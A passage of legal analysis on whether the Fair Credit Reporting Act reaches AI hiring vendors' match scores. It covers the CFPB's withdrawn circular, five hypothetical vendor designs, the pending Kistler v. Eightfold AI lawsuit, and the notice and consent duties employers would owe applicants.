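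The judges said twice that they were not deciding whether the site was a consumer reporting agency, so the case doesn't settle that question. It was the first federal appeals ruling on this use of Section 230, according to Morrison Foerster's *Fourth Circuit Addresses Whether the CDA Bars Fair Credit Reporting Act Claims*. It binds only the federal trial courts of Maryland, Virginia, West Virginia and the Carolinas. In *Fourth Circuit Takes a Wrecking Ball to Zeran and Section 230*, the law professor Eric Goldman (2022) called the opinion "terrible" and said it seemed to overwrite core parts of Zeran, the court's own founding decision on Section 230 immunity.

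Even a judge who shared Goldman's view would have to ask who provided the information, and only the vendor, possibly together with the employer, creates a match score. The defense is stronger if the vendor faithfully copies a public profile that is wrong, because someone else provided the error.

### The CFPB's reading and what it is worth now

In its October 2024 circular, the CFPB said that employers must follow the Act when they base decisions on background dossiers and algorithmic scores from outside companies. It told enforcement agencies to check whether the employer used the data for employment purposes and whether the company that produced the report "assembled" or "evaluated" consumer information to do so.

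The CFPB read those words broadly. A company could meet the test by collecting consumer data to train an algorithm that scores workers for employers. The CFPB's example was the driving app described earlier. Its developer could be assembling or evaluating information if it generated the scores with data from public sources or from its other employer customers. In each case, the data come from somewhere other than the employer that receives the report.

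In a footnote on software providers, the CFPB argued that the FTC's 1997 view suited software that a customer bought once and ran without the developer's help, whereas developers now license their products and maintain them continuously. It said a provider could be a consumer reporting agency if it assembled or evaluated consumer information to develop the software, or if the software itself assembled or evaluated information about a worker to produce reports. The CFPB distinguished Zabriskie on the ground that Fannie Mae wanted to establish whether loans were eligible for purchase, a motive it said hiring vendors lack.

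The second route would cover too much. A spreadsheet that ranks applicants by typing speed also "evaluates information" in some sense, and the statute applies to a person who engages in a practice, not to a program. Without a further condition about who controls the software, this reading would mostly erase the difference between a tool and a service. The point about training data is stronger because it concerns something the vendor does itself.

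The CFPB withdrew the circular in 2025 as part of a mass withdrawal of its guidance, though the circular had never bound companies or courts. Courts used to defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, but mostly when the agency had set it out in a formal rule, so the circular would probably not have qualified. The Supreme Court ended that deference in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), which requires judges to interpret statutes themselves. They may still give weight to an agency's view, depending on how well reasoned and consistent over time it is. The Second Circuit treated the FTC staff's guidance as persuasive in this way in Kidd's case.

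By this measure the circular carries little weight, because it departed from the FTC staff's position and the CFPB withdrew it the next year. But the withdrawal does not make the opposite reading correct, and the 1997 letter is also only as persuasive as its reasoning.

### Five vendors for one hospital

Suppose a hospital hiring intensive-care nurses is considering five products, each built differently. Real products often combine these designs. Because the definition covers a company that engages only "in part" in assembling or evaluating information about consumers, one feature could make the vendor a consumer reporting agency for the reports that depend on that feature.

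The simplest product applies filters that the hospital writes. The hospital types in that nurses need a license and three years in intensive care, and the software hides everyone who falls short. It is doubtful that the vendor evaluates anything, so the vendor very likely wins. A recruiter with enough time could get the same result by hand, whereas lenders could not reproduce Desktop Underwriter's results that way, and the vendor closely resembles the seller in the 1997 letter. The vendor's parser does decide what each résumé contains, and it could harm a qualified nurse by misreading a date and hiding the résumé, but a court would probably hesitate to rule that reading a date is evaluating a person.

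The next product is a model that the vendor trains on 8,000 of the hospital's past applications and uses to score its new ones, with no outside data. The vendor can argue that it isn't the one evaluating and that it furnishes nothing to a "third party," since the hospital gets back an analysis of its own records. Who runs the model probably matters most. If the hospital runs it on its own computers and the vendor never handles an application, the vendor has only supplied a tool. If the vendor hosts the model, chooses the features and retrains it every few months, it looks a lot like the firm with 30 résumé readers, though this version could go either way. The CFPB's driving-app example would leave the vendor out because all the data comes from the employer that gets the report, but the example's footnote might bring it back in.

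Applicants have a stronger case when the vendor trains its model on many employers' data. If a vendor pools 300,000 past applications from 60 hospitals, a nurse's score depends on how other nurses fared at places where she never applied. The dispute is again over "assembling or evaluating," specifically whether collecting training data counts. The Act's definition covers "information on consumers" and does not require that they be the same consumers whom the reports describe. The vendor would reply that the Act protects people from bad information about themselves, and that the vendor furnishes no reports on the past applicants. A judge might well accept that reply. But the current applicants don't need to win this point, because evaluating is enough, and the pooled data is good evidence that the vendor does the evaluating. No single hospital could have built this model, so its standard for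 a promising nurse is the vendor's. The vendor has little to argue on the purpose requirement, because it sells the scores for hiring.

The fourth vendor adds public disciplinary records from the state nursing board and whatever it finds on the nurse's public profiles to each application. This is plainly assembling, and background-check companies do the same. The vendor could dispute only the purpose of the additions, and only for those that serve something other than choosing whom to hire, such as a current phone number that lets recruiters reach her. The LinkedIn ruling is little help to this vendor because the nurse gave her profile to a networking site, not to the vendor. Section 230 might protect the vendor from a claim over a false entry that it copied accurately, but under the Fourth Circuit's reasoning it would not protect the vendor from a claim that it refused to show her the file.

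The last vendor keeps applicants' files and reuses them for other clients. The nurse applies to one hospital in March and explains a gap in her employment. When she applies to another hospital in September, the vendor scores her using the March application and the first hospital's rejection. A credit bureau works in much the same way, with lenders in place of hospitals. Section 1681a(g) defines a person's "file" as everything an agency records and retains about them, however it is stored. The argument that the vendor is only a tool for analyzing a client's own data fails here, because the second hospital never had the March records.

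This vendor's only real argument is about its purpose, and it depends on what the nurse asked for. If she filled in one common application and told the vendor to send it to several hospitals, the vendor was carrying out her request when it passed her answers along, much as LinkedIn did for its members. That argument doesn't cover the rejection, which she did not ask the vendor to pass along.

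## The lawsuit against Eightfold AI

Kistler v. Eightfold AI Inc. may be the first case in which a court decides whether the FCRA covers a match score. The two applicants who brought it allege that Eightfold trains its model on many employers' data, adds material from public websites and keeps applicants' files for later use. If they are right, the product combines the designs of the last three vendors in the hospital example. Eightfold disputes part of that description and denies that the Act applies to its software.

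### Two applicants

Erin Kistler, who lives in Los Angeles, has a degree in computer science and about 19 years' experience managing products and projects. In December 2025 she applied for two senior product manager jobs at PayPal through a URL containing "eightfold.ai/careers". Sruti Bhaumik, of Walnut Creek, California, has more than 10 years' experience in project management. In July 2025 she applied to Microsoft for a job in responsible AI and received an automated rejection two days later. She applied for another Microsoft job in December. Neither woman got an interview.

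In their *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act*, the plaintiffs say that nobody gave them the separate written notice required before an employer obtains a report, or a copy of any report before turning them down. They don't know what scores they received and don't point to a particular error in them, which applicants can hardly do if they never see a report. They therefore had to build their case from web addresses, rejections and what Eightfold publishes about its product.

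The plaintiffs sued on January 20, 2026, in the state court for Contra Costa County, where Bhaumik lives. Their lawyers include the nonprofit Towards Justice and Jenny Yang, a former chair of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces job discrimination law. They sued only Eightfold, not PayPal or Microsoft. They want to represent everyone in the United States whom Eightfold's tools evaluated for a job within the time limit for suing, plus a separate class of Californians. The complaint formally puts each class at more than 100 people, but Eightfold has over 100 customers, including Starbucks, Chevron and Morgan Stanley, and advertises that it screens millions of candidates.

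### The product in the complaint

Kistler and Bhaumik took most of their description from Eightfold's data sheets, privacy policy, patent and engineering blog, so the company will find the outline hard to deny. Polenberg is right that marketing isn't sworn evidence and doesn't show how the platform works for every customer, but that is a reason to examine Eightfold's internal documents rather than dismiss the suit before anyone has seen them.

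According to the complaint, Eightfold combines the applicant's résumé and application with public material about the person's career, such as blogs, publications and conferences. It also uses the employer's HR records, data on people in comparable jobs at other companies, and its own inferences about the applicant's personality and future. Its privacy policy lists LinkedIn, GitHub and Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, as sources of professional data.

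Eightfold matches applicants to jobs in three steps, according to a post by one of its engineers on the company's blog. First, a language model converts the job description and the applicant's profile into embeddings. Next, the software calculates features that a person could interpret, such as how much the applicant's skills overlap with those the job needs, how the applicant's recent and predicted future job titles compare with the opening, and whether past employers resemble the hiring company. One group of features compares the applicant with people who have done the job well and with the hiring manager. Finally, a trained model combines the features into one prediction, which Eightfold reports as a Match Score from 0 to 5 in half-point steps. The employer sees the applicants in ranked order.

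An applicant could not check some of these features from her résumé alone. Her resemblance to the hiring manager depends on the manager's career, and a predicted job title cannot yet be verified.

Eightfold says that when it trained the model on past pairings of candidates and jobs, it used each feature as it stood at the time. This keeps the model from learning from later events, such as a promotion the candidate received a year afterward. The company's marketing gives interviews, offers and hires as examples of the outcomes the model learns from. These are all employers' decisions, so if they are the only labels, a high "likelihood of success" reflects whom employers chose, not how well anyone did the job. Eightfold may also use other labels, since its patent is for predicting which candidates are most likely to be hired and to succeed.

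The two women also read the privacy policy as allowing Eightfold to use the applications it keeps to evaluate other people, as well as the same applicant for another job.

### What Eightfold disputes

Epstein Becker Green's *Workplace AI Regulation in 2026* (2026), a law firm's guide for employers, quotes Eightfold's reply that its platform "operates on data intentionally shared by candidates or provided by our customers." Eightfold has also denied scraping social media, which means copying profiles in bulk with software. That denial responds more directly to the press coverage than to the complaint. Bloomberg Government's *Eightfold AI Sued Over ‘Hidden’ Reports on Job Applicants* (2026) describes the case as being about data scraped from online sources, whereas Kistler and Bhaumik mostly write that Eightfold "gathers" and "assembles" data. A company can gather profiles without scraping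 them, such as by buying them from a supplier.

The reply is hard, but not impossible, to reconcile with a privacy policy that names LinkedIn and GitHub. A programmer who posts code on GitHub has, in a sense, intentionally shared it with everyone. The policy might also cover a different product, such as a tool that finds people who haven't applied. Kistler and Bhaumik need evidence that Eightfold used this kind of data to score applicants.

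The plaintiffs' most alarming allegation has the least support so far. They say that Eightfold collected their social media profiles, location data, device activity and cookies, but they allege this "upon information and belief," the legal phrase for something a plaintiff believes but cannot yet prove. Summaries of the case can also make a large number sound worse than it is. Lee and Loring (2026) write in *AI Hiring Under Fire* that the suit accuses Eightfold of scraping personal data on over one billion workers. The complaint takes that figure from Eightfold, which advertises that its model incorporates the profiles of more than 1 billion people. Most of them presumably never applied for a job through Eightfold, and the suit is about reports on people who did.

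Eightfold has not had to admit or deny each allegation, because it first asked the court to dismiss the case. Still, the parties do not seem to seriously dispute that employers pay for the platform, that it scores applicants on this scale, or that Eightfold trained the model.

### The case so far

Eightfold moved the lawsuit from state to federal court on March 2, according to AI CERTs (2026), a certification company, and it became No. 3:26-cv-1768 in the Northern District of California. Defendants can usually do this when a lawsuit includes a claim under federal law. The judge there must follow the Ninth Circuit's decision on Fannie Mae's mortgage software. The move also adds a requirement, because federal courts can hear a claim only from someone who has suffered a concrete harm. If the judge found no such harm, she would have to send the case back to Contra Costa County rather than dismiss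 it.

Eightfold moved to dismiss the case in April. Both sides had finished their written arguments by July 9, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers held a hearing on August 4. She had not ruled when Epstein Becker Green described the case around the start of September, and *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026) still treated the question as open on October 1. The motion appears to be undecided as of early December 2026.

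On a motion like this one, the judge assumes that the facts in the complaint are true and asks whether they would be a violation. She does not decide whether Eightfold used GitHub profiles. If she denies the motion, the case moves to discovery, where each side must hand over documents and answer questions under oath.

### The plaintiffs' premises and Eightfold's answers

Kistler and Bhaumik's federal claim fails unless Eightfold assembles or evaluates information about applicants, the result bears on something like their personal characteristics, Eightfold furnishes it to employers, and employers use it, or are expected to use it, in deciding whom to hire. If all four conditions hold, Eightfold is a consumer reporting agency, its scores are consumer reports, and the Act's duties apply.

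On assembling and evaluating, Eightfold answers that its software analyzes what applicants themselves provide, inside the employer's own systems. The stored profile of Kistler would do much to settle this. If it contains only what she typed and uploaded for PayPal, Eightfold did not assemble much, and the plaintiffs must rely on "evaluating." Who did the evaluating would then depend on whether the model ran on Eightfold's servers, whether PayPal had its own model or shared one with other customers, and how much PayPal could change when it set up the opening. If the profile also contains a GitHub page she never mentioned, the plaintiffs have an ordinary case of assembling, much like a background check.

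Eightfold also argues that a Match Score is not a consumer report because it measures fit with a position, not a trait of the person. The strength of that argument depends on what the recruiter sees. If the recruiter sees only a number beside a name, both sides have an argument. If the screen also shows inferred skills, a predicted career path or a label such as "introvert," Eightfold has to defend that information as well as the number.

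Eightfold answers the claim that it furnishes reports to third parties by saying that employers integrate its software into their HR systems for internal use. On this view, PayPal scored Kistler itself, using Eightfold's software. The contract would show whether PayPal bought a license or a service, and the system's records would show where the calculation took place. But it probably matters most whether a score draws on data the applicant gave to a different employer. Both of Bhaumik's 2025 applications named in the complaint went to Microsoft, so even if the first affected her score in the second, Eightfold could say that Microsoft was just consulting its own records. Kistler has applied to Microsoft, Netflix and PayPal since 2022. If PayPal's score of her drew on what she had sent to Netflix, PayPal was not analyzing its own data, and it would be hard to call that internal use.

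The fourth premise, that employers use the scores in choosing whom to hire, looks the safest. Eightfold assumes in its own argument that employers use the software on applicants, and the statute also covers information that someone only expects them to use. It is less certain that the score affected these two women. Bhaumik's rejection after two days could have come from a low score, a screening question, a recruiter who read quickly or a job that was already filled. Microsoft's records should show whether anyone opened her application and what triggered the rejection email.

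If the Act does apply, the federal claim relies on two alleged failures by Eightfold. The first is that it supplied reports without getting employers to certify that they had notified applicants and obtained their permission, and that they would follow the Act's other rules for hiring. The second is that it did not tell employers about their responsibilities or take reasonable steps to make sure that only permitted users got the reports, for permitted purposes. The plaintiffs infer both failures from having received none of the notices. That inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because an employer can sign a certification and then ignore it. Eightfold probably never asked for certifications, since it doesn't consider itself a consumer reporting agency. Its contracts with PayPal and Microsoft would show whether it did.

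The complaint also describes the Act's rules on accuracy and on giving people their files, but in their federal claim Kistler and Bhaumik don't accuse Eightfold of breaking those rules, so they don't have to show that their scores were wrong. They allege that the violations were willful, which affects damages, and they cite the CFPB's 2024 circular as published guidance that Eightfold should have followed. The CFPB had withdrawn the circular by December 2025, when both women were applying for jobs. The plaintiffs can still argue that Eightfold knew the text of the statute, but a statute whose meaning lawyers dispute is weaker evidence of willfulness than a notice addressed to the industry.

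### Why the plaintiffs need not prove bias

Most lawsuits over hiring software concern discrimination. In the best known, Mobley v. Workday, applicants claim that Workday's screening tools disadvantage people because of race, age or disability. To win such a case, applicants usually have to show how the software treats different groups, which requires data on many people and experts to analyze it.

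Kistler and Bhaumik don't need to prove that Eightfold's scores are biased or inaccurate, because the FCRA regulates how companies supply and use reports. If the scores were consumer reports and Eightfold supplied them without the employers' certifications, it broke the law even if the scores were fair to every group and always picked the best candidate. Epstein Becker Green notes that this theory avoids the discrimination framework entirely.

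Most of the proof would come from contracts, system design and standard forms, which are the same for large groups of applicants. That makes the case easier to run as a class action than one in which each applicant must show why an employer rejected her. It also means the plaintiffs could win without anyone testing whether the scores favor men over women or predict good work.

### Opinions from outside the case

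Some lawyers on the consumers' side support the view that the Act applies. Daniel Cohen warned employers in Bloomberg Government that the law may already apply when software scores, ranks or filters candidates, but only if the software uses information related to consumer reports. The parties dispute whether Eightfold's does. In a press release quoted by Built In, Yang said that companies are turning down qualified workers because of assessments the workers "have never seen and cannot correct." Congress had this kind of harm in mind in 1970, but an employer that built its own scoring model and kept the results secret could cause a similar harm, and the FCRA would not require it to show applicants anything.

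Polenberg, who makes the fullest public case for Eightfold, argues that the Act regulates whoever operates a reporting function, not whoever builds the tools. He says an AI model only responds when an applicant submits a résumé, and its developer doesn't choose the applicant or control what the employer does with the result. But if responding to requests put a company outside the Act, the Act would cover very little, because credit bureaus work the same way. Experian produces a credit report when a lender asks for one, and it doesn't choose who applies for a car loan or control what the lender does with the report.

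His comparison with database software is better. A company that sells a database does not become a reporting agency because its customers store personal data in it. Eightfold's platform also stores data, but employers pay for its ranking as well, and a database ranks people only by rules its owner writes.

Polenberg suggests that courts ask who gathered and analyzed the information, who delivered a report to someone else, and who controlled the system, including what data went in, how users interpreted the results and how long the data was kept. These questions are sensible, but they may not lead to the answer he expects, because control seems to be divided. The employer defines the job and interprets the ranking, while the plaintiffs say Eightfold chooses the outside sources, trains the model and keeps the data. The Act covers a company that engages "in whole or in part" in assembling or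 evaluating information, so the employer's share of the control would not necessarily exempt Eightfold.

Some of the legislatures he would leave the matter to are already acting. Epstein Becker Green reports that Colorado's new law on automated decisions takes effect in January 2027, and that from October 2027 a Connecticut law will require some employers to tell applicants which decision software they use and what kinds of personal data it analyzes. Legislatures can write such rules to fit the technology, but a judge has to apply a statute from 1970. However, the firm's list of what Connecticut's notice must contain does not include a copy of the applicant's score, so the new laws may not replace what the FCRA would give applicants.

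Congress can also narrow the Act if it thinks the law reaches too far. FTC staff had taken the position that the Act covered outside investigators whom employers hire to look into misconduct, and in 2003 Congress exempted those investigations. It could also exempt AI vendors if covering them proved unworkable.

Lawyers who advise employers mostly avoid predicting the result. ZwillGen describes the suit as an attempt to apply a statute written long before algorithmic hiring to a Match Score, while Fisher Phillips' *Job Applicants Sue AI Screening Company for FCRA Violations* says it could be the first to argue that an AI tool can lead to an FCRA violation. CDF Labor Law's *AI Lawsuit Pushes the Boundaries of AI Litigation* (2026) and JD Supra suggested that more cases might follow. So far, Kistler is the case commentators use to illustrate the FCRA theory, and Mobley, the leading case against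 another vendor, does not depend on that theory. Law firms have an interest in warning clients about waves of lawsuits, but the reasoning is sound enough, because if one vendor's scores are consumer reports, plaintiffs' lawyers will look for other vendors that work the same way.

The FCRA has no register of consumer reporting agencies, so it is misleading to call Eightfold an "unregistered" one, as some of this commentary does. A company becomes a consumer reporting agency through what it does, and it can be one for years without considering itself one.

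### What a win would establish

If Judge Gonzalez Rogers denies the motion, she will have decided that the facts Kistler and Bhaumik allege could amount to a violation. Eightfold could still show in discovery that PayPal's profile of Kistler contained only her own application. Other judges could disagree, even in the same district, and only an appeal to the Ninth Circuit would produce a rule for the western states. Long before that, other applicants could copy the complaint, and employers would probably start asking their vendors for certifications and disclosure forms as a precaution.

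A final judgment for the plaintiffs would go further and establish that Eightfold was a consumer reporting agency when it supplied these scores. Its reasoning would apply easily to other vendors that pool employers' data or reuse applications, but not to software that applies an employer's own filters. The judgment would not establish that the scores were inaccurate or discriminatory, or directly settle whether PayPal or Microsoft, which are not defendants, broke the law. Applicants could sue those companies separately, and the companies would have to explain why they bought consumer reports without giving the required notices.

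If Eightfold wins, the effect on the industry would depend heavily on the judge's reasoning. If she finds that the complaint has too few facts showing that Eightfold added outside data to these women's files, she would probably let them amend it, and the ruling would have little effect on other vendors. If she rules that the Act doesn't cover software that analyzes an applicant's own materials for one employer, vendors that work only from résumés would be much safer, but those that add public records would still be exposed. A ruling that the employer does the evaluating whenever it licenses the software would protect nearly all vendors, and might tempt background-check companies to repackage their reports as software.

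Even a broad ruling for Eightfold on the FCRA might not end the case, since Kistler and Bhaumik also sued under two California statutes, including the ICRAA. A federal judge who dismisses the federal claim can often decline to decide the state claims and return them to state court. The parties could also settle, as in many class actions. Applicants might then get some money and perhaps a new notice on Eightfold's application pages, but no court would have decided whether a match score is a consumer report.

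## Notice and consent before and after a rejection

If a match score is a consumer report, both the vendor and the employer that buys it have duties to the applicant. Section 1681b(b) requires certain steps before the vendor sends the score, and more steps before the employer rejects anyone because of it. Section 1681m requires a notice after the rejection. These rules suit an employer that orders a background check on one finalist. An employer that scores every applicant would have to apply them to rejections that software can issue in seconds, or to a ranked list on which nobody is formally rejected.

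### Before the vendor sends a score

The employer must certify to the vendor that it has made the required disclosure and obtained the applicant's permission, that it will send the pre-adverse action notice if one becomes due, and that it will not use the report in violation of equal employment opportunity law. The vendor must give the employer the official summary of applicants' rights, which the employer later passes on.

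The U.S. Code requires the employer to certify that it "has complied" with the duty to inform the applicant, but an employer normally signs its contract with a software vendor months before most applicants apply. The software could solve this problem by attaching a certification to each application. The promise about discrimination is harder to make honestly, because an employer that has never compared the scores of men and women has little idea whether relying on them would break the law.

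The written disclosure must stand alone, though the applicant may sign her permission on the same page. FTC staff say that the disclosure cannot be part of the job application and that the employer may not add a request to waive rights under the Act. An employer that takes applications online would therefore need to put the disclosure on a separate page before the "submit" button, since the software may start scoring as soon as the application arrives. One form can also cover reports throughout a person's employment, if it makes that clear.

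The form only has to state that the employer may obtain a consumer report for employment purposes. It does not have to mention a model, a score or the sources of the data. FTC staff allow a brief description of what consumer reports are, provided that it doesn't distract from the disclosure. An employer that explained its ranking software on the same page could therefore break the rule, and would have to put the explanation in another document.

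Consent also gives the applicant little bargaining power. FTC staff note that the Act neither prohibits an employer from rejecting someone who refuses permission nor expressly authorizes it. An applicant who objects to the score probably has to look for work elsewhere.

Congress made one exception for remote applications. In 1998 it allowed trucking companies and similar employers to get permission by phone or computer from applicants they had dealt with only remotely. These employers can also skip the pre-adverse action notice and instead tell a rejected driver within three business days. Almost any online application is now made "by mail, telephone, computer, or other similar means," but the exception covers only jobs under transportation safety regulation. An office employer that recruits online can therefore hardly claim that Congress overlooked remote applications.

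The U.S. Code's *Public record information for employment purposes* places a further duty on vendors that add public records. A vendor that reports records likely to hurt someone's chances of a job must either tell the person at the time, naming the employer, or maintain strict procedures to keep the records complete and up to date. For example, a vendor that sends a hospital a nurse's disciplinary record would have to do one or the other. If the vendor only lowers her score because of the record, it can argue that it has not reported the record, and she might never find out that it was used.

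### Whether a low rank is a denial

Section 1681a(k) defines adverse action in employment as a denial of employment or "any other decision for employment purposes" that adversely affects a current or prospective employee. The definition covers firing and discipline as well as rejection.

An employer that tells its software to reject everyone who scores below 2.5 is denying those people employment. The FTC's 1999 guide for employers, *Using Consumer Reports*, covers a similar case, in which an employer gets 100 applications for cashier jobs and plans to eliminate people with poor credit histories. The FTC said the employer must send each of those applicants a copy of their report before rejecting them. The same should be true if the employer uses a match score instead of a credit report, since the score is also a consumer report.

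The employer in the 1,000-applicant example has no cutoff. Its recruiters read the top 50 applications, hire 10 people and stop. The employer can argue that it made no decision about the applicant ranked 400th, because her application is still in the system and a recruiter could open it tomorrow. This argument has some force while the jobs are open. But the employer decided whose applications to read and then gave all 10 jobs to other people. Once the jobs are filled, she has applied for work and not received it, and the definition does not require that anyone considered her individually or sent her a rejection.

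The definition of adverse action also has a catch-all for any action or "determination" that is adverse to a consumer's interests and made in connection with her application. FTC staff discuss it mainly for decisions outside credit, insurance and employment, such as rentals, and a judge might hold that only the definition's more specific employment language applies to jobs. Even so, the catch-all suggests that Congress did not want the notices to depend on whether a business used the word "denied."

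Whether a person is owed notice depends heavily on whether they applied. FTC staff take the view that lenders owe no notice to people left off a mailing list for credit offers, because those people have not asked for credit. A nurse who never applied but ranks 180th in a recruiter's search is in much the same position, unlike the applicant in 400th place, who asked for the job.

### When the decision happens

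The date of the adverse action matters because the applicant must receive a copy of the report before then. Under the FTC's 1999 guide, an employer considering several employees for one promotion must send the final notice once it has selected somebody else. By that logic, the applicant ranked 400th on a list is rejected no later than when the last job is filled, and possibly earlier, when the recruiters decide to stop after 50.

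When a filter rejects applicants automatically, the timing of the decision is less debatable, but compliance is harder. According to Fisher Phillips, the applicants suing Eightfold allege that employers used its scores to filter candidates before any human review. An employer might reply that it made the real decision when it chose the cutoff, before any report existed. FTC staff have rejected a similar argument about criminal records, saying that an employer must send the applicant a copy of the report even if the record automatically disqualifies them.

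The employer would therefore have to build a delay into the software between sending the applicant a copy of the report and rejecting her. The program could compute a score of 2.0, send her the copy a second later and mark her as a possible rejection. FTC staff accept a copy that goes out as soon as the employer receives the report. They then expect the employer to wait a reasonable time, which depends on the circumstances and has no fixed length. Bhaumik's first rejection from Microsoft came two days after she applied, so even a prompt copy would have left her at most two days to respond.

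A pause before rejection may not help an applicant much if the software hides her application during the wait while recruiters hire from the people above the cutoff. The jobs may be gone by the time she reports an error. The FTC explains in a more recent guide that advance notice lets the person review the report and tell the employer if it is correct. But § 1681b(b)(3) does not require the employer to keep a job open or change its decision.

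### Whether the score caused the rejection

The employer owes the notices only if the adverse action is "based in whole or in part" on the report. The Supreme Court interpreted that phrase in Safeco v. Burr, a 2007 case about insurers that used credit reports to set prices for new customers. According to Simpson Thacher's *Safeco Insurance Co. of America v. Burr* (2007), the customers argued that insurers owed a notice to anyone who did not get the lowest possible rate.

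The Supreme Court disagreed. It accepted the insurer GEICO's argument that an adverse action is based on a report only if the report was necessary to it (Brooks, 2007, *Safeco Insurance Company of America v. Charles Burr*). WilmerHale's *Supreme Court Decision Regarding Standard for "Willful" Violations of the FCRA* explains that GEICO had taken no adverse action because considering the customer's credit had not worsened his rate. The Court compared his rate with the one he would have received with a neutral credit score, not with the best rate available. In *Babb v. Wilkie* (2020), an age discrimination case, the Court quoted Safeco's view that "based on" ordinarily indicates a but-for cause, meaning one without which the result would not have happened.

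This test conflicts with advice the FTC has given employers. The 1999 guide gives the example of an applicant rejected more for his lack of experience than for his poor credit history. The FTC said he should get both notices because the report was a factor. Under Safeco, the employer could answer that it would have rejected him anyway. Yet in 2011, four years after the ruling, FTC staff still wrote that a landlord must send a notice if a report "contributed in any way" to a denial. A court would follow Safeco, but a careful employer would probably follow the staff's advice, since an unnecessary notice costs little to send and a missing one can lead to a lawsuit.

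Causation is usually easy to show when an employer uses a cutoff. An applicant who scored 2.0 but would have gone on to a recruiter with a 2.5 lost that chance because of the score. When the employer uses a ranked list, causation depends on what the employer would have done without the software, and there are several plausible possibilities.

If the recruiters would have spent 83 hours reading all 1,000 applications without the score, then all 950 unread applications went unread because of it. If they would have read only the first 50 to arrive, and arrival order is unrelated to score, about 2 or 3 of those 50 would also be in the top 50 by score. The other 47 or 48 went unread because of the software, and the employer's records would show whose they were. If the recruiters would have picked 50 at random, each applicant had only a 5 percent chance of being read, so the employer could say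 of any one of the 950 that she would probably have gone unread anyway.

GEICO's method gives the strangest answer, that no single score harmed any of the 950 applicants whose applications went unread, even though the scores together determined which applications the employer read. The method replaces one applicant's score with a neutral one, in the middle of the list, and leaves the others unchanged. The applicant in 400th place would fall to about 500th, so her score helped her. The applicant in 900th place would rise to about 500th and still go unread. The method suits insurance better, because an insurer can offer one customer a good rate without taking it from another, while an employer with 10 jobs cannot do the same with jobs.

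An employer could also argue that applicants are harmed only by losing a job, not by having their applications go unread. With only 10 jobs, at most 10 of the 950 could have been hired, and nobody knows which. The applicants could answer that the definition of "adverse action" covers any decision for employment purposes that adversely affects them, which should include a decision not to consider them. That seems right, so the best evidence is how the employer handled applications before it bought the software. If its recruiters used to read every application, it will have trouble showing that the 950 would have gone unread anyway.

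### The paperwork for 1,000 applicants

The table shows what each applicant would receive, assuming that the score is a consumer report, that every applicant gives permission, and that the employer would have read every application if it had not used the software.

| Document | When | Who gets it | What it contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certification | Before the vendor sends any score | The vendor | The employer's promises about permission, notices and discrimination |
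| Disclosure and permission form | Before the software scores the application | All 1,000 applicants | A statement that the employer may obtain a consumer report |
| Pre-adverse action notice | After scoring, a reasonable time before rejection | 950 to 990 applicants | A copy of the report and a summary of rights |
| Adverse action notice | After rejection | The same 950 to 990 | The vendor's contact details and the rights to a free copy and to dispute errors |

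The range reflects the 40 people whose applications the recruiters opened but who were not hired. If a recruiter rejected one of them after an interview and would have done so whatever the score, Safeco suggests that no notice is due. If the recruiter used the score to choose between two good candidates, the one not hired should get both notices. The 10 people who got jobs need only the first form. In total, applicants would receive at most 2,980 messages.

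Sending the notices would be cheap, because the software already has everyone's email address. The simplest approach would be to send all 1,000 applicants their scores as soon as the model produced them, and to send the final notices when the jobs were filled. The employer can have the vendor do this, but FTC staff say the employer remains liable if the vendor doesn't. Handling the replies would probably cost more, since 990 rejected applicants would know their scores and whom to contact.

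It is less clear what counts as a "copy of the report" for a match score. The recruiter sees a list that names other people, and the employer could not sensibly send each applicant the whole list. FTC staff treat some lists of people as a series of reports, one for each person, so the copy would probably be the applicant's own entry. The applicant should see what the recruiter sees about them, such as a score of 2.5, a set of inferred skills and a predicted next job. If the recruiter sees only the score, the copy could be a single line.

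Because applicants receive a copy of the report sent to the employer, vendors have an incentive to tell employers less. According to FTC staff, an employer may not black out the names of sources in an investigative report, but the reporting agency may omit them before sending the report to the employer. A vendor could similarly keep its features and inferences on its own servers and send only a score. The applicant would then receive a complete copy of the report without an explanation of the score.

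The final notice must give the vendor's name, address and telephone number. It must also tell the applicant that she has 60 days to ask the vendor for a free copy of her report and that she can dispute inaccurate or incomplete information. The notice may be oral, and 15 U.S.C. § 1681m(a) sets no deadline for it. An employer that fails to give some notices has a defense if it shows that it maintained reasonable procedures to comply, but this defense applies only to § 1681m, not to the requirement to give the applicant a copy of her report before rejecting her.

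The notice must also state that the reporting agency did not make the decision and cannot give the specific reasons for it. That is accurate when a credit bureau sends a lender a list of debts. It is less obviously true of a vendor whose software ranks applicants or sends the rejections itself. FTC staff say that an employer may not include the statement if it is false, and their example is an employer that asked the agency for an opinion on whether to hire the applicant. A match score comes close to such an opinion. An employer that set the cutoff can reasonably claim the decision as its own, but it is still awkward to say that the vendor cannot give the reasons, because the vendor may be the only company that knows why an applicant scored 2.5.

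### The shorter sequence for renters

A landlord that buys a tenant score doesn't have to take most of the steps required of an employer. It must certify its purpose to the reporting agency, but it doesn't need to give the renter a separate disclosure document or get her written permission. It owes her a notice under § 1681m only after it has turned her down.

Some actions short of rejection also require notice. FTC staff say that a landlord must notify the renter if it charges a higher rent or a larger deposit because of a report. For example, if a landlord asks for two months' deposit instead of one because a screening company recommended accepting the renter "with conditions," the renter is entitled to a notice even though they got the apartment.

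The timing of the notice hurts renters more than the missing forms do. If a report wrongly lists an eviction, the renter may first learn of it from a notice that arrives after the landlord has signed a lease with someone else. She can correct the record for her next application, but not in time for this one. A job applicant has a chance, in principle, to point out the error before the employer decides.

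### Lenders must give reasons, but employers need not

None of these documents has to include the reasons for the applicant's score of 2.5 or how much the score mattered. FTC staff say the Act does not require a user to give reasons for its decision, or even to identify which information in the report contributed to it. If the résumé parser wrongly recorded a two-year gap in an applicant's career, she would learn that her score was low but not that the software had recorded the gap.

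Lenders have a stricter duty under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), a 1974 law against discrimination in lending. A lender that rejects an applicant must either give its specific reasons, such as "unable to verify employment," or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. The law does not cover hiring or most landlords' decisions about tenants, because these are not decisions about credit.

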